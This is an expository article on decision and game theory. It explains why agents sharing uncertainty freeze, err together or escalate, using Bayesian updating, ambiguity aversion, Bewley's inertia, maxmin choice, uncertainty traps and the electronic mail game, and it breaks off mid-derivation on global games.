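# How Shared Uncertainty Makes Agents Freeze, Err Together or Escalate

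## What does it mean for several agents to share the same uncertainty?

Agents share an uncertainty when the best choice for each of them depends on a fact they cannot fully observe, and when each also has to guess what the others will do. The agents may be people, firms, governments or computer programs. Examples include depositors who wonder whether their bank is sound, firms considering whether to enter an untried market, and governments that watch each other's troops.

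Decision theory and game theory describe three ways such a group can go wrong. The agents can freeze, because each keeps to the status quo unless another option is clearly better (inertia) or because nobody wants to move alone. They can err together when they all trust weak evidence and change their beliefs more than it warrants (overinference). Or they can escalate when one side reads an ambiguous act as hostile and responds with a hostile act of its own. Any of these can be a blunder or the best choice available at the time.

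### Two countries and two radars

North and South are neighbouring countries. Each watches the border with a radar that sometimes shows an attack when there is none. Tonight, North needs to know whether South has launched an attack. Decision theorists call a fact of this kind the *state*, short for "state of the world". South knows whether it has attacked, but it does not know what North's radar shows or whether North has attacked. In other cases nobody knows any part of the state, as when several firms consider a product that no one has yet tried to sell.

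An alarm is a *signal*, an observation that can mislead and whose probability depends on the state (or on another agent's act). North's alarm is a *private signal* because only North sees the screen. If a joint monitoring station sent its alarms to both capitals on an open line, those alarms would be *public signals*, because both governments would see them and each would know that the other did.

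Before the radar shows anything, North's government gives some probability to an attack, its *prior*. After the alarm it should hold a revised probability, the *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other, and it is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal by how many times more probable the signal is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose North puts the chance of an attack on any given night at 1 in 1,000, which makes the prior odds 1 to 999. The radar raises an alarm in 90% of real attacks and on 1% of quiet nights, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the prior odds by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%. The alarm is strong evidence, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by about eleven to one.

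A silent screen is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about a tenth, and it lowers the probability of an attack to roughly 1 in 9,900. A second alarm, from an equally good radar with independent errors, multiplies the odds by 90 again and raises the probability to 89%. If the same flock of geese set off both radars, the second alarm adds almost no evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online guide to mathematics, gives the rule in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In base ten, North's log odds start at −3.0, the alarm adds 1.95, and they end at −1.05. The alarm adds 1.95 whatever the prior, which makes it easier to separate the strength of the evidence from the conclusion.

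### Risk, ambiguity and strategic uncertainty

North's engineers can count false alarms over thousands of quiet nights, so the 1% is a known frequency. A gamble with known probabilities involves *risk*. The 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack is much less well supported, because there is no long run of comparable nights on which South did or did not attack. North's advisers might agree only that the chance lies somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. This is *ambiguity*, where the agent has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. After one alarm, applying Bayes' rule to each end of that range gives North a posterior between just under 1% and 48%. The radar's error rates are still exact, so the width of this range comes from the prior.

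The standard demonstration that people treat ambiguity differently from risk is a thought experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's, an economist then at the RAND Corporation. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and each of the other sixty is black or yellow in a proportion nobody reveals. Someone will draw one ball, and the player chooses between bets that pay $100:

| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
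|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second | Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people take red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Both favoured bets have a known chance of winning. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes such people as conservative. They do not expect the worst, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimate suggests.

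He had no experimental data, but others soon collected some. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews decades of tests in which students, actuaries, managers and trade union leaders mostly behaved as he had predicted. But several experiments found that people prefer the ambiguous bet when the known chance of winning is small, perhaps because the unknown chance might be much better. The aversion also shrinks considerably when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side. So agents with the same ambiguous information can differ in how much they dislike the ambiguity.

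People have long disputed whether the dislike is a mistake. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that it is. If a fair coin decides between the two bets most people favour, red and "black or yellow", the overall chance of winning is one half. If the coin instead decides between the two bets they turned down, "black" and "red or yellow", the overall chance is also one half, because the chances of those two bets add up to one whatever the urn contains. Anyone who holds both of the usual preferences ought to prefer the first coin flip to the second, yet the two are the same gamble. An early reply, which Machina and Siniscalchi attribute to Brewer, was that the argument needs a player who is free to bet on either side. Players in the laboratory have that freedom, but it is much less clear that North does, since it cannot choose to be the party that profits if South attacks.

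An agent faces *strategic uncertainty* when it does not know what the other agents will do, even if it knows their interests. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, analysed experiments that isolated this uncertainty by leaving subjects uncertain only about each other's choices. Strategic uncertainty can also be ambiguous, if an agent has no single probability for the others' acts. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) distinguishes this ambiguity from uncertainty about what follows once the others have acted. The same paper cites an experiment by Ivanov that used games to classify people and found 22% averse to ambiguity, 46% neutral and 32% fond of it. These results differ greatly from those of the urn experiments, which is a reason not to assume that the urn results apply when other players are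 involved.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Take away the radars and let North and South know each other's interests. Strategic uncertainty remains, and a two-by-two game shows why. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use a game in which mutual peace pays each side 1 and mutual hostility pays each side 0. A country that is hostile towards a peaceful neighbour gets g, which is less than 1, and the peaceful neighbour loses l. With g = 0.5 and l = 1 the payoffs are as follows, North's first:

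| | South peaceful | South hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **North peaceful** | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| **North hostile** | 0.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a *coordination game*: each agent wants to act if the other acts and to hold back if the other holds back. Here acting means keeping the peace. If both are peaceful, a country that switches to hostility drops from 1 to 0.5. If both are hostile, a country that switches to peace drops from 0 to −1. Neither side gains by changing course alone in either case, so both outcomes are stable, or in the language of game theory both are Nash equilibria. Peace is better for everyone, and that alone does not bring it about. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky build on this game by adding mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding, three different things a country may not know about its rival.)

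How sure must North be of South before peace is its better choice? Let p be the probability that South will be peaceful. Peace pays North p − l(1 − p) on average, and hostility pays gp. The two are equal at

p = l / (1 − g + l)

which is 2/3 with these payoffs. North should keep the peace if it thinks South at least 67% likely to do the same. Raise the loss from being caught off guard to l = 3 and the figure climbs to 86%, although mutual peace is worth exactly as much as before. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) turns this kind of threshold into a measure, for experiments on repeated games: the wider the range of beliefs under which the safe option is better, the more strategic uncertainty the players face. The working assumption behind the experiments is that people then retreat to the safe option more often.

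Agents can have good information about the state and still face this difficulty. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) analyses players who are unsure of each other's type but start from the same correct prior. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can both exist under the same payoffs and the same beliefs about types. Something outside the payoffs has to determine which one occurs, and the paper suggests history, framing or communication.

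The state comes back in if the payoffs themselves depend on it. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, start from an example with two investors. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other invests as well and θ − 1 if the other does not, where θ is the state. Above 1, each should invest whatever the other does, and below 0 each should stay out. Between 0 and 1 there are again two stable outcomes. In a fuller version of the model the investors do not know θ. Each sees a public signal y and a private signal x, and forms the estimate

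(σ²y + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²)

where σ is the typical error of the private signal and τ the typical distance of θ from the public one. The less reliable a signal, the smaller its weight. With σ = 1 and τ = 2, an investor who reads 0.2 in the public report and 0.8 in her own research should expect 0.68. Her neighbour has read the same report but done different research, and will arrive at a different number. The two share a state and a public signal without sharing a belief.

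Each investor also learns from the public report something about what the other has read. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Without common knowledge, agents who all know that acting together would benefit them may still not act.

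### What counts as a failure

Suppose North waits after its single alarm, and the attack turns out to be real. The odds against an attack were eleven to one, so a strike made sense only if waiting during a real attack would be more than eleven times as bad as starting a war by mistake. If it would not, North made a good decision, and the terrible outcome was bad luck.

People find this hard to accept when they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles together with their results, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so the result should not have affected their ratings. Yet they rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. The first experiment had only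 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again.

Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, makes the same distinction for intelligence agencies. An estimate fails in one sense if it proves wrong, and in another if the analysts used their evidence poorly. The American judgment before 2003 that Iraq had active weapons programmes failed in the first sense. Jervis also finds real errors in how the analysts used their evidence, but he thinks that correcting them would have made the analysts less certain without fundamentally changing their conclusion.

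The test, then, is whether the agents did worse than they could have done with the information they had. For a single agent, this means comparing its choice with the one that maximizes its expected payoff after updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A group needs a different comparison. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) supposes that the agents could agree in advance on a rule for turning signals into actions, but could not pool their signals once they arrived. The rule with the highest expected payoff is the best the group could do under those conditions.

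Suppose two investors in Morris and Shin's game have only the public report, which leads them to expect a θ of −0.1, and both stay out. If θ later proves to be 0.5, they have missed a profit but have not failed, because on the information they had, even investing together would have lost money on average. Now suppose the report leads them to expect 0.3, and each stays out because she expects the other to. Each chooses correctly given that expectation, since investing alone would lose her 0.7 on average. The pair has still failed, because with the same information they could have followed a rule of investing at 0.3, which would have earned each of them 0.3 on average. Mutual hostility between North and South is the same kind of failure when both would have kept the peace had they expected it of each other.

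Agents who want to match each other's actions rely heavily on public signals, so errors in those signals change what they do. This reliance can look excessive even when it isn't. Angeletos and Pavan show that it is excessive in some economies, but that in a standard model of investment with spillovers between firms, agents pay *too little* attention to public news for the good of the group.

The test is lenient in that it takes the information as given, even though an agency that neglected to recruit sources, or two governments that never installed a telephone line, may deserve blame for what they did not know. Jervis therefore judges the collection of evidence separately from its analysis. Ambiguity is a bigger problem because the test requires a probability. If North's prior is anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the cost ratio needed to justify a strike after one alarm could be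 anywhere from about 1.1 to 111. For any ratio in between, some priors in the range support striking and others support waiting, so North's information is not enough to show that either choice is a mistake.

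## Why does not knowing the state stop an agent from committing?

After a single alarm, North puts the chance of an attack anywhere from just under 1% to 48%. That range can support both striking and waiting, but North still has to do one or the other. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Two of the best known often lead to the same inaction, but if waiting during a real attack would be ten times as bad as starting a war by mistake, North would wait under one and strike under the other. Even without ambiguity, an agent may have reason to hold back because better information may be on its way.

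### Moving only for a clear improvement

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986, drops this assumption. The agent has a set of probabilities for the state and prefers one option to another only if that option has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. If the probabilities disagree about which option is better, the agent has no preference. Bewley then adds inertia as a separate assumption: the agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers something else.

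Take a bet that wins 10 or loses 10, where the probability p of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Its expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which runs from −2 to +2. The agent refuses. The other side of the bet is worth 10 − 20p, which also runs from −2 to +2, and the agent refuses that too. Someone with a single probability would want one side or the other, unless the probability were exactly one half. Nor is this ordinary indifference, because a small bonus would tip an indifferent agent into accepting. Raise the prize to 11 and the bet still loses 1.6 on average when p is 0.4. The prize has to exceed 15 before the bet is good under the whole range.

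Bewley was partly trying to explain why people seldom bet outside casinos and race tracks, even though they disagree all the time. If two people hold different single probabilities for an event, there are odds at which both expect to profit from a wager. In his theory, people bet with each other only if one person's lowest probability exceeds the other's highest. Ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.7 overlap, so no odds suit both people. He thought the same reluctance might explain why some insurance markets do not exist and why wages change so little.

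In Bewley's main version, the status quo is the plan the agent was already following when a new option came up. If North's plan is to stay at peace, it waits after the alarm. But if its forces have standing orders to launch at the first alarm, launching is the status quo, and inertia leads to war.

### Judging each option by its worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler published a different rule in 1989. Their agent also has a set of probabilities, but it can rank every option. It finds each option's lowest expected value over the set and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Economists call this *maxmin* choice.

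An agent who owns only cash can trade an asset that pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The agent knows only that the probability of the asset paying 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it judges each option by its worst-case expected payoff. It can buy, do nothing or sell short, which means taking the price now and owing whatever the asset later pays. At a price of 0.5, the worst case is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for buying and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for selling short. Doing nothing yields 0, so the agent does nothing. It buys only below 0.4 and sells short only above 0.6. An agent who was sure that the probability was 0.5 would buy at any price below 0.5 and sell short at any price above it.

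This no-trade zone comes from Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*. They describe beliefs by weights that may add up to less than 1. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, give an example in which an asset pays 3 with weight 0.4 and 1 with weight 0.3. The missing 0.3 could belong to either outcome, so the probability of the high payment ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 and the expected payment from 1.8 to 2.4. At any price in between, the investor neither buys nor sells. Chateauneuf and Ventura also show that, for the zone to appear, it is enough that the weights of an event and its opposite never add up to more than 1 and that the investor does not seek risk.

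Up to this point maxmin choice and Bewley's theory agree. They part once the agent already has something at stake, as in the last three rows of this table:

| Situation, with the ranges used above | Bewley's agent | Maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owns no asset, price 0.5 | stays out | stays out |
| Owns the asset, can sell at 0.5 | keeps it | sells |
| Faces a loss of 100, can insure for 50 | stays uninsured | insures |
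| North after one alarm, plan is peace | waits | strikes |

In the third row, the probability of the loss is between 0.4 and 0.6. Bewley's agent buys insurance only below 40, because at a higher price some probability in its range makes the policy worse than no insurance. The maxmin agent will pay up to 60, its worst expected loss without insurance. The same reasoning explains the last row. If a mistaken war is a loss of 1 and waiting during an attack is a loss of 10, the worst expected loss is 4.8 from waiting and about 1 from striking.

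A dislike of ambiguity makes an agent passive when inaction is safe, as it is for an investor with cash, but can push the agent to act when inaction is itself a gamble. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats Bewley's rule and the maxmin rule as complementary and derives both from one set of probabilities. It calls a choice objectively rational if it meets Bewley's standard and subjectively rational if it meets the maxmin standard. A strike by North would be rational only in the subjective sense.

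### Waiting for news

Now suppose that the probabilities are known. A project costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chance. Once the builder has spent the money she cannot get it back. Building today yields 10 on average. If she waits a year and learns the value, she will build only if it is 160, which gives her an even chance of gaining 60. At a discount rate of 10% that is worth

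0.5 × 60 / 1.1 ≈ 27

today. She should wait, although the project is profitable on average.

Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a general rule for such cases. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. In his model, delay is costly because construction costs rise. If the project costs 103 next year instead of 100, delay costs 3, ignoring discounting. There is an even chance of learning that the project is worth only 60, a mistake of 43 at next year's price. Half of 43 is 21.5, so waiting is better by 18.5.

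The advantage of waiting does not depend on the size of the good outcome. If that outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 160, building now would yield 430 on average and waiting would yield 448.5, so waiting would still be better by 18.5. The builder can collect the 1,000 either way, so waiting adds only the chance to avoid a loss. Economists, including Maoz, call this the bad news principle. It applies even to investors who enjoy risk. The value of waiting can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel ran simulations with plausible values and found that it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

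The builder gains from waiting only if she will know more next year than she does now. Otherwise, waiting just postpones an average profit of 10. Bernanke points out that uncertainty that will not shrink soon has no effect on the timing of investment. Bewley's agent, by contrast, can stay out of a project even if nobody will ever learn more about it. She does so, for example, when the chance of the good outcome could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so that the average profit lies between −10 and 30.

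To explain why investment across an economy can fall so suddenly, Bernanke imagines a country that imports energy, just after the exporters have unexpectedly formed a cartel. The country's firms can build machinery that uses a lot of energy or machinery that saves it, but they cannot convert one kind into the other. Which kind is better depends on whether the cartel lasts, so firms may hold on to resources that earn nothing until they find out. Investment can therefore collapse even if no firm is pessimistic and machinery looks like a better holding than idle resources in every period.

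### Letting someone else go first

The builder in the example learns the project's value merely by letting a year pass. Often someone has to try a thing before anyone can learn what it is worth. Suppose two firms can each build the same project, and that a finished project reveals the value of both. If neither builds this year, neither learns anything, and each gets one last chance next year. A firm's average payoffs are:

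| | Other firm builds now | Other firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait** | 27 | 9 |

The 9 is the profit of 10 received a year late. Unlike players in a coordination game, each firm wants to act only if the other does not, and each would like to see the other go first. Economists call the result strategic delay. *Uncertainty Traps* (Fajgelbaum, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2014) lists Chamley and Gale (1994) among the early studies of it.

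If the firms cannot agree on who goes first and both behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to build with a probability of 5%. At that probability, waiting pays 0.05 × 27.3 + 0.95 × 9.1 = 10, the same as building. Both firms then wait 90% of the time. If they drew lots to choose the pioneer, each would earn 18.6 on average instead of 10. With eleven firms, the chance that at least one goes first falls from about 10% to 5.5%, because each has more neighbours to wait for.

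### How low activity keeps everyone uninformed

Fajgelbaum and colleagues model an economy in which firms share beliefs about a common state, such as productivity, that drifts over time. Each firm that invests produces a noisy public signal about that state. An uncertain firm has reason to hold back, both because it dislikes risk and because it may learn more by waiting.

A simplified version, in the online lecture QuantEcon's *Uncertainty Traps*, leaves out the value of waiting but comes with numbers that make it possible to follow the loop. Let V be the variance of the firms' beliefs about the state, which measures how uncertain they are, and M the number of firms that invest. In the next period the variance is

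V′ = 0.98 / (1/V + M/2) + 0.25

Each investing firm adds to what everyone knows, and the drift of the state adds 0.25 of new uncertainty every period. Let μ be the state that firms expect. With the lecture's values, a firm invests if its own cost is below

μ + 2.8 − 0.75V

Costs vary from firm to firm around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

In normal times μ is 0, about 96 of 100 firms invest, and the signals they produce hold V down to 0.27. If bad news lowers μ to −4, only about 17 firms invest, but their signals still keep V near 0.34. Investment then recovers when expectations do.

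A worse shock, to −8, lowers the cost below which a firm will invest to −5.4, so low that almost certainly no firm invests. With no signals coming in, V nearly doubles in one period and reaches 2.5 after ten. Because the firms know that the state tends to drift back to normal, after a hundred periods they expect it to be at −2.9. If they were no more uncertain than before the shock, about 41 of them would be investing again. But V has risen to nearly 11, which lowers the cost a firm will accept to −8.3, so the firms are even less willing to invest than on the day of the shock, although they are much more optimistic.

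In the full model, too, the economy recovers quickly from small shocks, but a large one can leave it stuck with high uncertainty and low investment until sufficiently good news arrives. Fajgelbaum and colleagues call this an *uncertainty trap*. Under their assumptions the equilibrium is unique and the history of shocks alone determines whether firms invest, so the trap does not depend on any firm's fear that the others won't invest.

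Firms in this economy invest too little because each ignores the value of the information it gives the others. A planner can correct this with a subsidy, but Fajgelbaum and colleagues prove that the trap can persist even under the best policy. The planner knows no more than the firms do, so to get out of the trap it would have to pay for investments that may well turn out badly. When uncertainty is high enough, it does better to wait.

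Suppose that in the two-firm example the chance that the project is worth 160 falls to one in five. On average, the first firm to build then loses 20, and a firm that waits and watches gains 0.2 × 60 / 1.1, or about 11. With two firms, the loss is larger than the gain, so a planner would leave both idle. With three firms, the two followers gain about 22 between them, so it is worth paying one firm to build. Staying idle is therefore a failure for three firms but not for two, if failure means that the group could have done better with the information it had.

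Fajgelbaum and colleagues estimate the loop's effect by comparing their model with one in which uncertainty stays fixed. The loop makes the recession after a small shock 22% deeper and 40% longer, and the recession after a shock five times as large 35% deeper and 66% longer. For the American recession that began in 2007, it adds 1.8 percentage points to the depth and about two years to the recovery. The full model reproduces 93% of the output lost by 2015, compared with 70% for the model with fixed uncertainty. The two models give similar results for the milder recession of 1981–82, as expected if only large shocks push the economy into the trap.

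These figures show only that the loop could have prolonged the slump, since something else that lasts longer after large shocks might also fit them. Independent evidence supports parts of the mechanism. Fajgelbaum and colleagues cite research on Indian farmers adopting high-yielding seeds and on Italian industrial firms, both of which found that producers learn from their neighbours. During recessions, more people in the Michigan Survey of Consumers give an uncertain future as their reason for not buying large household goods. But recessions also cause uncertainty, so this pattern alone cannot show how much delay uncertainty causes. In the model, the downturn creates uncertainty, which then prolongs the downturn.

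### Is it rational to stay put?

Waiting for news is rational if the news is worth more than what the agent loses by waiting. It is harder to judge whether Bewley's inertia is rational, because it does not depend on any news. He argues that rationality permits inertia but does not require it. In his view, a rational agent pursues its goals as well as it can, and an agent with no preference between two options cannot be acting against its goals by keeping the one it has.

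An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money for certain if it chooses haphazardly between options it cannot rank, but it can avoid this by keeping to the status quo. The risk of such losses is the usual objection to incomplete preferences. Suppose an asset pays 100 or nothing, with the probability of payment between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with 55 in cash has no preference between the cash and the asset, so it might swap the cash for the asset. Later it might sell the asset for 45, again without going against any preference, and would then have lost 10 for certain. An agent that keeps to the status quo refuses the first swap, and if it already owned the asset, it would refuse to sell for 45. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, report a more general result by Mandler that in simple settings, agents who keep to the status quo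 do not end up with dominated outcomes, meaning outcomes worse than another they could have had.

The defence is weaker when the agent could have seen the new option coming, and Bewley's own example shows this best. A man will earn either 3 or 5 later, and puts the chance of the low income between 1/6 and 1/3. He borrows 2 now, ignoring a small chance that someone will offer him insurance against the low income. Someone then offers him 2 units if his income is low in return for 1 unit if it is high. He turns the offer down because the insurance makes him worse off if the chance of a low income is only 1/6. Yet he could have borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to accept the offer if it came. That plan would have been better under every probability in his range, however unlikely the offer was.

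Bewley answers that nobody can plan for everything. A sensible person works with a rough plan and abandons it only for a clear gain, which also avoids constantly reconsidering it. He admits that "rational" becomes ambiguous once people's ability to plan has limits. His defence therefore works best for real surprises, and does little to excuse a government or firm that could easily have foreseen the choice and prepared for it.

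Inertia also blocks less trade than the betting example suggests. Chambers and Melkonyan point out that the earlier no-trade results assume people's income in each state is fixed. A farmer can change his income in each state, for instance by irrigating, which gives him more in a drought and less in a good year. Two farmers with identical land and beliefs may then choose different methods, neither of which is better under every probability. Because their methods differ, they may be able to rearrange production and trade so that both have more in both wet and dry years. Even Bewley's agents would accept this, since gaining in every state leaves them better off under every probability.

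*Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports experiments in which subjects kept to the status quo disproportionately often. It also reports a substantial bias of the same kind in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. But people may stick with a health plan for many reasons, including the effort of comparing it with others, and Bewley's theory covers only some of them. When the probabilities are known, his range shrinks to a single number and the agent should take any option with a higher expected value than the status quo, so the theory can't explain inertia in those cases.

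To test his theory more directly, Bewley suggested offering people insurance against an event of unclear probability, such as losing a job, that would harm only some of them. Under standard theory, those at risk should be willing to pay at least as much as the others would charge. If inertia affects their choices, they may offer less. Bewley cites an experiment by Einhorn and Hogarth that tends to confirm such a gap, but he also lists other possible causes, including the suspicion that the other party knows more. Ellsberg's urns cannot settle whether the theory is right, because Bewley's agent has no preference between the bets and could choose either.

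## Why do agents who would all gain by acting together still hold back?

Better information about the state of the world does not always lead a group to act. Two agents can both know that they would gain by acting together, want the same outcome and be free to talk, yet still hold back because neither is sure that the other will act. Game theorists have traced this hesitation to surprisingly small doubts. In experiments, people often overcome such doubts, but they do much worse when they must pay to prevent a shared loss without knowing how much is enough.

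### Two generals and a messenger

In the *coordinated attack problem*, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they will win, but a division that attacks alone will suffer a catastrophic defeat, so neither general will attack unless he believes the other will too. Because of fog, the generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp, where he may be caught.

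The eastern general sends word that he will attack at dawn. He does not know whether the messenger arrived, so he cannot count on his colleague. If the messenger does arrive, the western general sends him back with a confirmation. But the western general does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and without it the eastern general may stay in camp. Each further confirmation that arrives adds another layer of "he knows that I know", but whoever sent the last message does not know whether it arrived, so no finite number of messages makes the plan common knowledge.

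*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) states the argument as a proof. Suppose that each general attacks only if he believes the other will, that each is aware of his own decision to attack, and that they commonly believe all this. Then they will attack only if they commonly believe that both will attack, and the messenger can never bring about that common belief. Lederman finds this conclusion absurd, and imagines the generals explaining to their queen that they weren't ready to attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages.

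### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a version of the problem with probabilities and payoffs. In the variant that Lederman uses, a fair coin decides whether the state is good or bad for joint action. Holding back always pays 0. In the bad state, acting costs a player 2 whatever the other does. In the good state the payoffs are as follows, Ann's first:

| | Ben acts | Ben holds back |
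|---|---|---|
| **Ann acts** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Ann holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Only Ann learns the state directly. If it is good, her computer sends a message to Ben's, and each computer then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has the same small chance ε of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

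Let ε be 0.1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, the state is bad and she holds back. If Ben's has sent nothing, either the state is bad (prior probability 0.5) or it is good and Ann's first message got lost (prior probability 0.05). The odds are therefore ten to one that the state is bad. Even if Ben were certain that Ann would act in the good state, he would lose 1.7 on average by acting, so he holds back too.

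Now suppose Ann's computer has sent exactly one message. She knows that the state is good, but she has had no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and Ben's reply got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own message is the missing one is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε)

or 53%. It is always more than one half, because Ben's reply could only go missing if Ann's message had first got through. If her message did not arrive, Ben's computer has sent nothing and he will hold back. Acting therefore earns Ann at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.58, and she holds back.

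The same argument applies to Ben when his computer has sent one message. He thinks it 53% likely that this message got lost, in which case Ann's computer has sent only one and she will hold back. So he holds back too, as does Ann after two messages, Ben after two, and so on. The doubt starts from a state that both players may know to be false, but it makes them hold back however many messages their computers send.

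A more reliable connection does not help. If one message in a thousand gets lost, the computers exchange about a thousand messages on average in the good state, but the player whose last message went unanswered still thinks it is more likely than not that the message never arrived. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari 2022) shows that, with payoffs of 2 for acting together and −4 for acting alone, acting on an unanswered message loses more than 1 on average, however small the chance that a message gets lost.

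Ann and Ben would do better with less communication. If Ben's computer could not reply, Ann could act whenever the state is good, and Ben could act whenever her message arrives. In the good state, Ann would earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average and Ben 0.9, and neither would want to deviate. With automatic replies, Ann would abandon this rule whenever no reply came. They therefore fail as a group, because a rule agreed in advance would have served both better.

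The result also depends on the payoffs. If Ann lost 0.5 instead of 2 by acting alone, she could expect up to 0.47 − 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.21 from acting after a single unanswered message, and the reasoning for holding back would fail at that step. The doubt spreads only if the loss from acting alone is greater than 1 − ε, which is roughly the gain from acting together.

### Why people act anyway

Rubinstein thought the result highly counterintuitive, and people in laboratory experiments do not behave as it predicts. Lederman cites experiments by Heinemann, Kneeland, Thomas and others on problems closely related to these two. Even the first time they play such games, people are fairly likely to act after only a few messages.

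The most popular explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. It takes one step to see that Ann holds back if her computer has sent nothing, a second to see that Ben does the same, a third to see that Ann holds back after one message, and a fourth to see that Ben does too. Someone who stops there finds no reason for Ann to hold back after two messages. *Level-k* models assign each player a maximum number of steps, and Lederman reports that they account for the data well.

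Lederman rejects the conclusion that the experimental subjects made a mistake which more careful people would avoid. Much of ordinary coordination has the same structure, and a theory which implies that people are nearly always irrational when they arrange to do something together is little use as a theory of sensible behaviour. People can also act while recognising that they lack some layers of knowledge. A general who has just received his fourth message can admit that he and his colleague lack common knowledge, and still reason that anyone who has received three messages will surely attack.

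Lederman blames the proof's assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann is reckless and will act once her computer has sent one message, while a cautious Ann would wait until it has sent two. Ben's computer has sent one. Either that message got lost (53%) and only a reckless Ann will act, or it arrived (47%) and Ann will act whether she is reckless or cautious. The chance that she acts is then 0.53 × 0.6 + 0.47 = 0.79. Ben needs this chance to be at least two thirds for acting to be worthwhile, so he should act, for an expected gain of 0.37.

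Even a cautious Ann will find it worthwhile to act once her computer has sent two messages, if she thinks it likely that Ben has such doubts about her. In Lederman's model, two rational players who are each certain that the other is rational can both act after two messages, as long as they are not also certain of each other's certainty. He shows that the gap in certainty can also come at any higher level, so the players may be certain of each other's rationality, and of each other's certainty, to any finite depth.

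This argument shows that acting can be rational, but leaves open whether holding back is irrational. In Lederman's example, one agent suspects that the other may be too bold. If Ben instead suspected that Ann might stay out however many messages arrived, this doubt about her rationality would give him one more reason to hold back. The experiments show which doubt is more realistic. If most people act after a few messages, a general who stays in his tent after seventeen is making an ordinary mistake about what his colleague will do. Morris (2004), in *Coordination, Communication and Common Knowledge*, also argues that these puzzles, though they seem remote, help us interpret the evidence on how people coordinate under uncertainty.

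### Investing on private research

Automatic replies over a faulty connection are an unusual source of doubt. Agents more often judge the same opportunity from slightly different evidence, and in 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that these small differences can have a similar effect.

They used the game of the two investors, in which investing pays θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other stays out. Two outcomes are stable when both know that θ lies between 0 and 1. Now suppose there is no public report and each investor has only her private signal. The errors in these signals are independent, average zero and have a typical size of σ. Games in which every player sees the state with a little private noise are called *global games*.

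Suppose each investor invests only if her signal is above some cutoff k. An investor whose signal is exactly k expects θ to be k. She has no reason to think that her research is more optimistic than the other investor's or less, so she gives an even chance to the other's signal being above the cutoff. If she invests, she can expect

k − 1/2

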